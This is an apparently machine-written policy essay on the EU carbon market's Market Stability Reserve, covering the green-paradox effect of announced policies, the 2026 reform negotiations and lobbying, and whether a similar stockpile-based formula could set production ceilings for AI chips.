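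In Gerlagh and colleagues' model, the 2019 price is €21 with the reserve and €7.50 without it. They chose these figures to match prices before and after the reform, so the model isn't independent evidence that the reform caused the increase. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) found signs of a bubble and suggested that traders were speculating on the effects of the 2018 reform. In that explanation, the reform still played a large role, but through expectations, because the price began rising sharply before the Commission had withheld any allowances under the new rules.

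### How a future policy can increase emissions today

Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant doesn't reduce total emissions, because other companies can use the allowances it no longer needs. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The reserve weakens this effect, because some of the unused allowances add to the surplus and lead to cancellations. The economist Grischa Perino calculated in 2018 that cutting emissions by one tonne that year would reduce the long-run total by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes.

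Gerlagh and colleagues found that the effect reverses if a government announces a policy years before it takes effect. Companies expect to need fewer allowances later, so they save fewer now and emit more. The surplus shrinks, the EU cancels fewer allowances, and total emissions can end up higher than without the policy.

A simplified example with two periods shows how. Suppose that in each period

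emissions = 100 − price

The government issues 100 allowances in the first period and plans to issue 40 in the second. For every two allowances that companies save, it cancels one of the 40. If the interest rate is zero, companies save until the price, p, is the same in both periods, because they would save more if they expected a higher price later.

Companies emit 100 − p in the first period, which leaves p allowances to save. In the second period they have these p allowances plus the 40 new ones, minus the p/2 that the government cancels. Demand equals supply when

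100 − p = 40 + p/2

which gives a price of 40. Companies save 40 allowances, the government cancels 20, and total emissions are 120.

Now suppose the government announces a subsidy for clean factories that will reduce demand by 15 in the second period. The equation becomes

85 − p = 40 + p/2

and the price drops to 30. Companies save only 30 allowances, the government cancels 15, and total emissions rise to 125. The table compares this with other timings of the same subsidy.

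| Subsidy | Saved | Cancelled | Emissions, period 1 | Emissions, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Takes effect at once, in period 1 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 65 | 115 |
| Takes effect in period 2, announced in period 1 | 30 | 15 | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| Takes effect in period 2 without warning | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

In general, each unit of demand that an announced policy will remove later raises total emissions by

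c / (h + 1 − c)

where c is the share of savings that leads to cancellation and h measures how hard it is to cut emissions in the first period compared with the second. Here c is 0.5 and h is 1, so the increase is one-third of 15, or 5. If c were 1, emissions would rise by the full 15. That is a reason to worry about the steeper response between 833 and 1,096 million, at least while the EU is cancelling what it withholds.

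Gerlagh and colleagues simulated the real market and found that cutting demand by a million tonnes in 2020 without advance notice would reduce total emissions by 0.97 million tonnes. If a cut of the same size were announced in 2020 but made in 2048 or later, total emissions would increase by 0.86 million tonnes.

### How serious the objection is

The simulation assumes that companies predict the market perfectly for decades, and Gerlagh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A factory owner who rarely thinks beyond the next few years won't save fewer allowances today because of a policy planned for 2048. The Commission also withholds allowances until 2048 in the simulation, but S&P Global reports expectations that the surplus will be below 833 million by 2028. From then on, a small change in savings would have no effect on supply. The real effect is therefore probably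 much smaller than 0.86, though it could return if the surplus grows again.

Other thresholds would have the same problem. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2019), in *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox*, proved that under any rule that bases supply on quantities, some reduction in demand will raise total emissions. But they don't recommend abolishing the reserve, because cancelling allowances still lowers emissions compared with the system before 2018.

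One of their remedies is to cut the future supply of allowances whenever a government announces a policy that will reduce demand. That would work for subsidies and coal phase-outs, but it would require politicians to make the case-by-case decisions that the reserve was meant to avoid. It also wouldn't help when demand is likely to fall for other reasons, such as changing consumer tastes.

The other remedy is to cancel more allowances when the price falls. Any expected drop in demand lowers the price, however far off the drop is, so this rule would always reduce supply in response. The EU has been reluctant to target a price in its main market, but its second carbon market, due to start in 2028 for heating and road fuel, will have a price trigger. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, ministers agreed that its reserve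 could release 40 million allowances when the price rises above €45 in 2020 prices. This trigger only adds supply when the price is high, so it doesn't solve the problem of announced policies.

### Changing the rule in 2026

In March 2026, EU leaders called for action on high energy prices, and some politicians wanted to weaken or suspend the carbon market. On April 1, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve and keep them for future shortages. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reports that some traders had expected a more drastic change.

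The institutions then bargained over how many allowances the reserve could hold before cancellation:

| Position | Limit |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | 400 million |
| Commission, April | No limit |
| Parliament, September | 650 million, from February 2027 |
| National governments, September | No limit until 2031, then 800 million |
| Agreement, October 20 | 700 million |

Parliament approved the agreement on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. National governments still had to adopt it formally.

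The new limit's start date matters because the Commission has been cancelling allowances above the old limit each January 1. Based on the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances at the end of 2026: the 400 million it started the year with, 184 million withheld by August and 63 million withheld since. Under the old limit, the EU would cancel 247 million of these. If the new limit takes effect in time, it will cancel none. Parliament's September version would have taken effect a month too late to prevent the cancellation.

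Ondřej Knotek, a Czech member of the European Parliament who voted for the change, called it small and cosmetic and did not expect it to affect prices immediately, according to Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. He is probably right about short-term prices, because the reserve releases no allowances until the surplus drops below 400 million. After that, a reserve of 700 million could supply the market for seven years instead of four.

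A larger reform, which the Commission proposed on July 17, is still under negotiation. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) explains that from 2028 the reform would halve the withholding rate to 12% and smooth the lower threshold. If the surplus were 360 million, for example, the Commission would release 40 million allowances instead of 100 million. From 2029 the thresholds would fall by 4% a year, because fixed thresholds become too loose as the market shrinks.

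Even 4% may be too slow. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that the yearly cap was 125% above the upper threshold in 2019 but would be about 40% below it by 2040. They expect the surplus to exceed a full year's cap by then. The proposal would also let the cap fall more slowly, adding 1.6 billion allowances in 2031–2040, about half as many as the EU has cancelled so far. An adjustment rule gives limited protection if politicians can change the supply it adjusts.

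### Predictability and lobbying

The formula has made the yearly decision very predictable. In early May 2026 the Commission announced that it would publish the surplus at 6 p.m. on May 29, and anyone could then calculate the new auction volume. No company could get a more favorable volume by meeting officials, whereas Nvidia's chief executive met officials before Washington reversed its H20 ban. The Commission kept withholding allowances under the existing formula while politicians argued about cancellation.

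Lobbying instead focuses on the formula's parameters. The EU has revised the reserve in 2018, 2023 and now 2026. Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* notes that the reserve was designed to remove a surplus but now also serves industrial competitiveness, energy security and geopolitics. The 2019 study of the price increase had warned that the 2018 reform might convince traders that "policy makers will not shy away from intervening again". Companies now have to predict revisions to the reserve as well as surpluses. Before the July proposal, the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets was advising producers on whether to sell or hold their spare allowances (Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher, *EU ETS free allowances*, 2026). Dozens of investment organisations asked governments for a predictable system, calling policy stability "the cheapest investment stimulus available to the EU", according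 to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

Still, changing the formula is slow and public. The 2026 amendment took almost eight months from proposal to final vote in Parliament, and everyone could see what each side wanted. American chip companies had much less warning of changes to export limits.

Politicians can easily work against the formula through separate discretionary decisions. By June 22, 2026, governments had sold 111 million allowances to raise €8 billion for the EU's recovery fund, S&P Global reports. In 2026 they were adding 381,000 of these allowances to each auction on the EU's common platform while the formula was withholding others. If the average price had been €50 instead of about €72, they would have had to sell 160 million to raise the same amount. A revenue target therefore adds more supply when the price is low, when a stability mechanism should add less.

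### Applying the rule to chips

A chip regulator could copy the formula by lowering the production ceiling when companies have too many unused chips. Suppose the normal ceiling is 3 million H100-equivalents a year and the upper threshold for unused chips is 800,000. If companies had 1.2 million in storage, the regulator would subtract the extra 400,000 and set the next ceiling at 2.6 million.

The biggest difference is that a company uses up an allowance when it emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, whereas a chip keeps working for years after its owner installs it. If companies installed 400,000 of their stored chips before the count, the unused stock would drop to 800,000 and the ceiling would return to 3 million. More computing capacity would be in operation, and the regulator would respond by allowing more production. This might suit a government that wanted a steady market for chips, but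 one worried about AI capabilities would need to count installed chips too.

Chips are also much harder to count than allowances, because a hidden chip works as well as a declared one, while an allowance is worthless unless it is in the registry. Because the owners of so many chips are unknown, a surplus calculated by subtracting chips in use from chips sold could easily be wrong by more than the size of the adjustment. Companies would also gain by making stored chips look in use, for example by plugging them in and running trivial jobs.

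An allowance saved in 2012 still covers one tonne, but chips lose value in storage, so the regulator would probably have to discount older chips when it measured the surplus. This loss of value also makes storing chips expensive, so companies would have less reason to build up the kind of surplus that carbon traders did.

Adding supply would also be slower for chips than for allowances. The EU can auction an extra 100 million allowances as soon as it decides to, because they are only entries in an account. A chip regulator could restore permission to make 400,000 chips just as quickly, but customers would have to wait for factories to make them unless a compute reserve already held finished chips.

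The anticipation problem would partly apply to chips. If governments announced strict limits on large training runs starting in 2030, AI companies would expect to need fewer chips then and would store fewer now. The regulator would see a small surplus and allow more production in the meantime. If companies instead expected the production ceiling to tighten, they would stockpile chips, and the regulator would respond by tightening it, as they had expected. Delay could make these swings worse, as it does for any rule based on old measurements.

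A jump at the threshold would be more dangerous in the chip market than in the carbon market because a few companies own most of the chips. A company with plenty of chips might leave some idle to push the surplus over the threshold, since the lower ceiling would hurt its smaller rivals more. Smoothing the threshold, as the EU did in 2023, would reduce the reward for doing this.

Fixed thresholds would also go out of date much faster for AI chips than for carbon allowances. The carbon market has been shrinking by a few percent a year, and the EU took until 2026 to propose thresholds that shrink with it. AI computing capacity has been growing so quickly that a threshold of 800,000 H100-equivalents could go from cautious to trivial between two revisions. Setting the threshold as a share of the previous year's production would avoid this. But the formula would still respond only to stockpiles,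 so it would leave the ceiling unchanged if a new model proved dangerous while few chips were in storage. An amendment as slow as the EU's would take eight months, and at METR's estimated rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would more than quadruple in that time.
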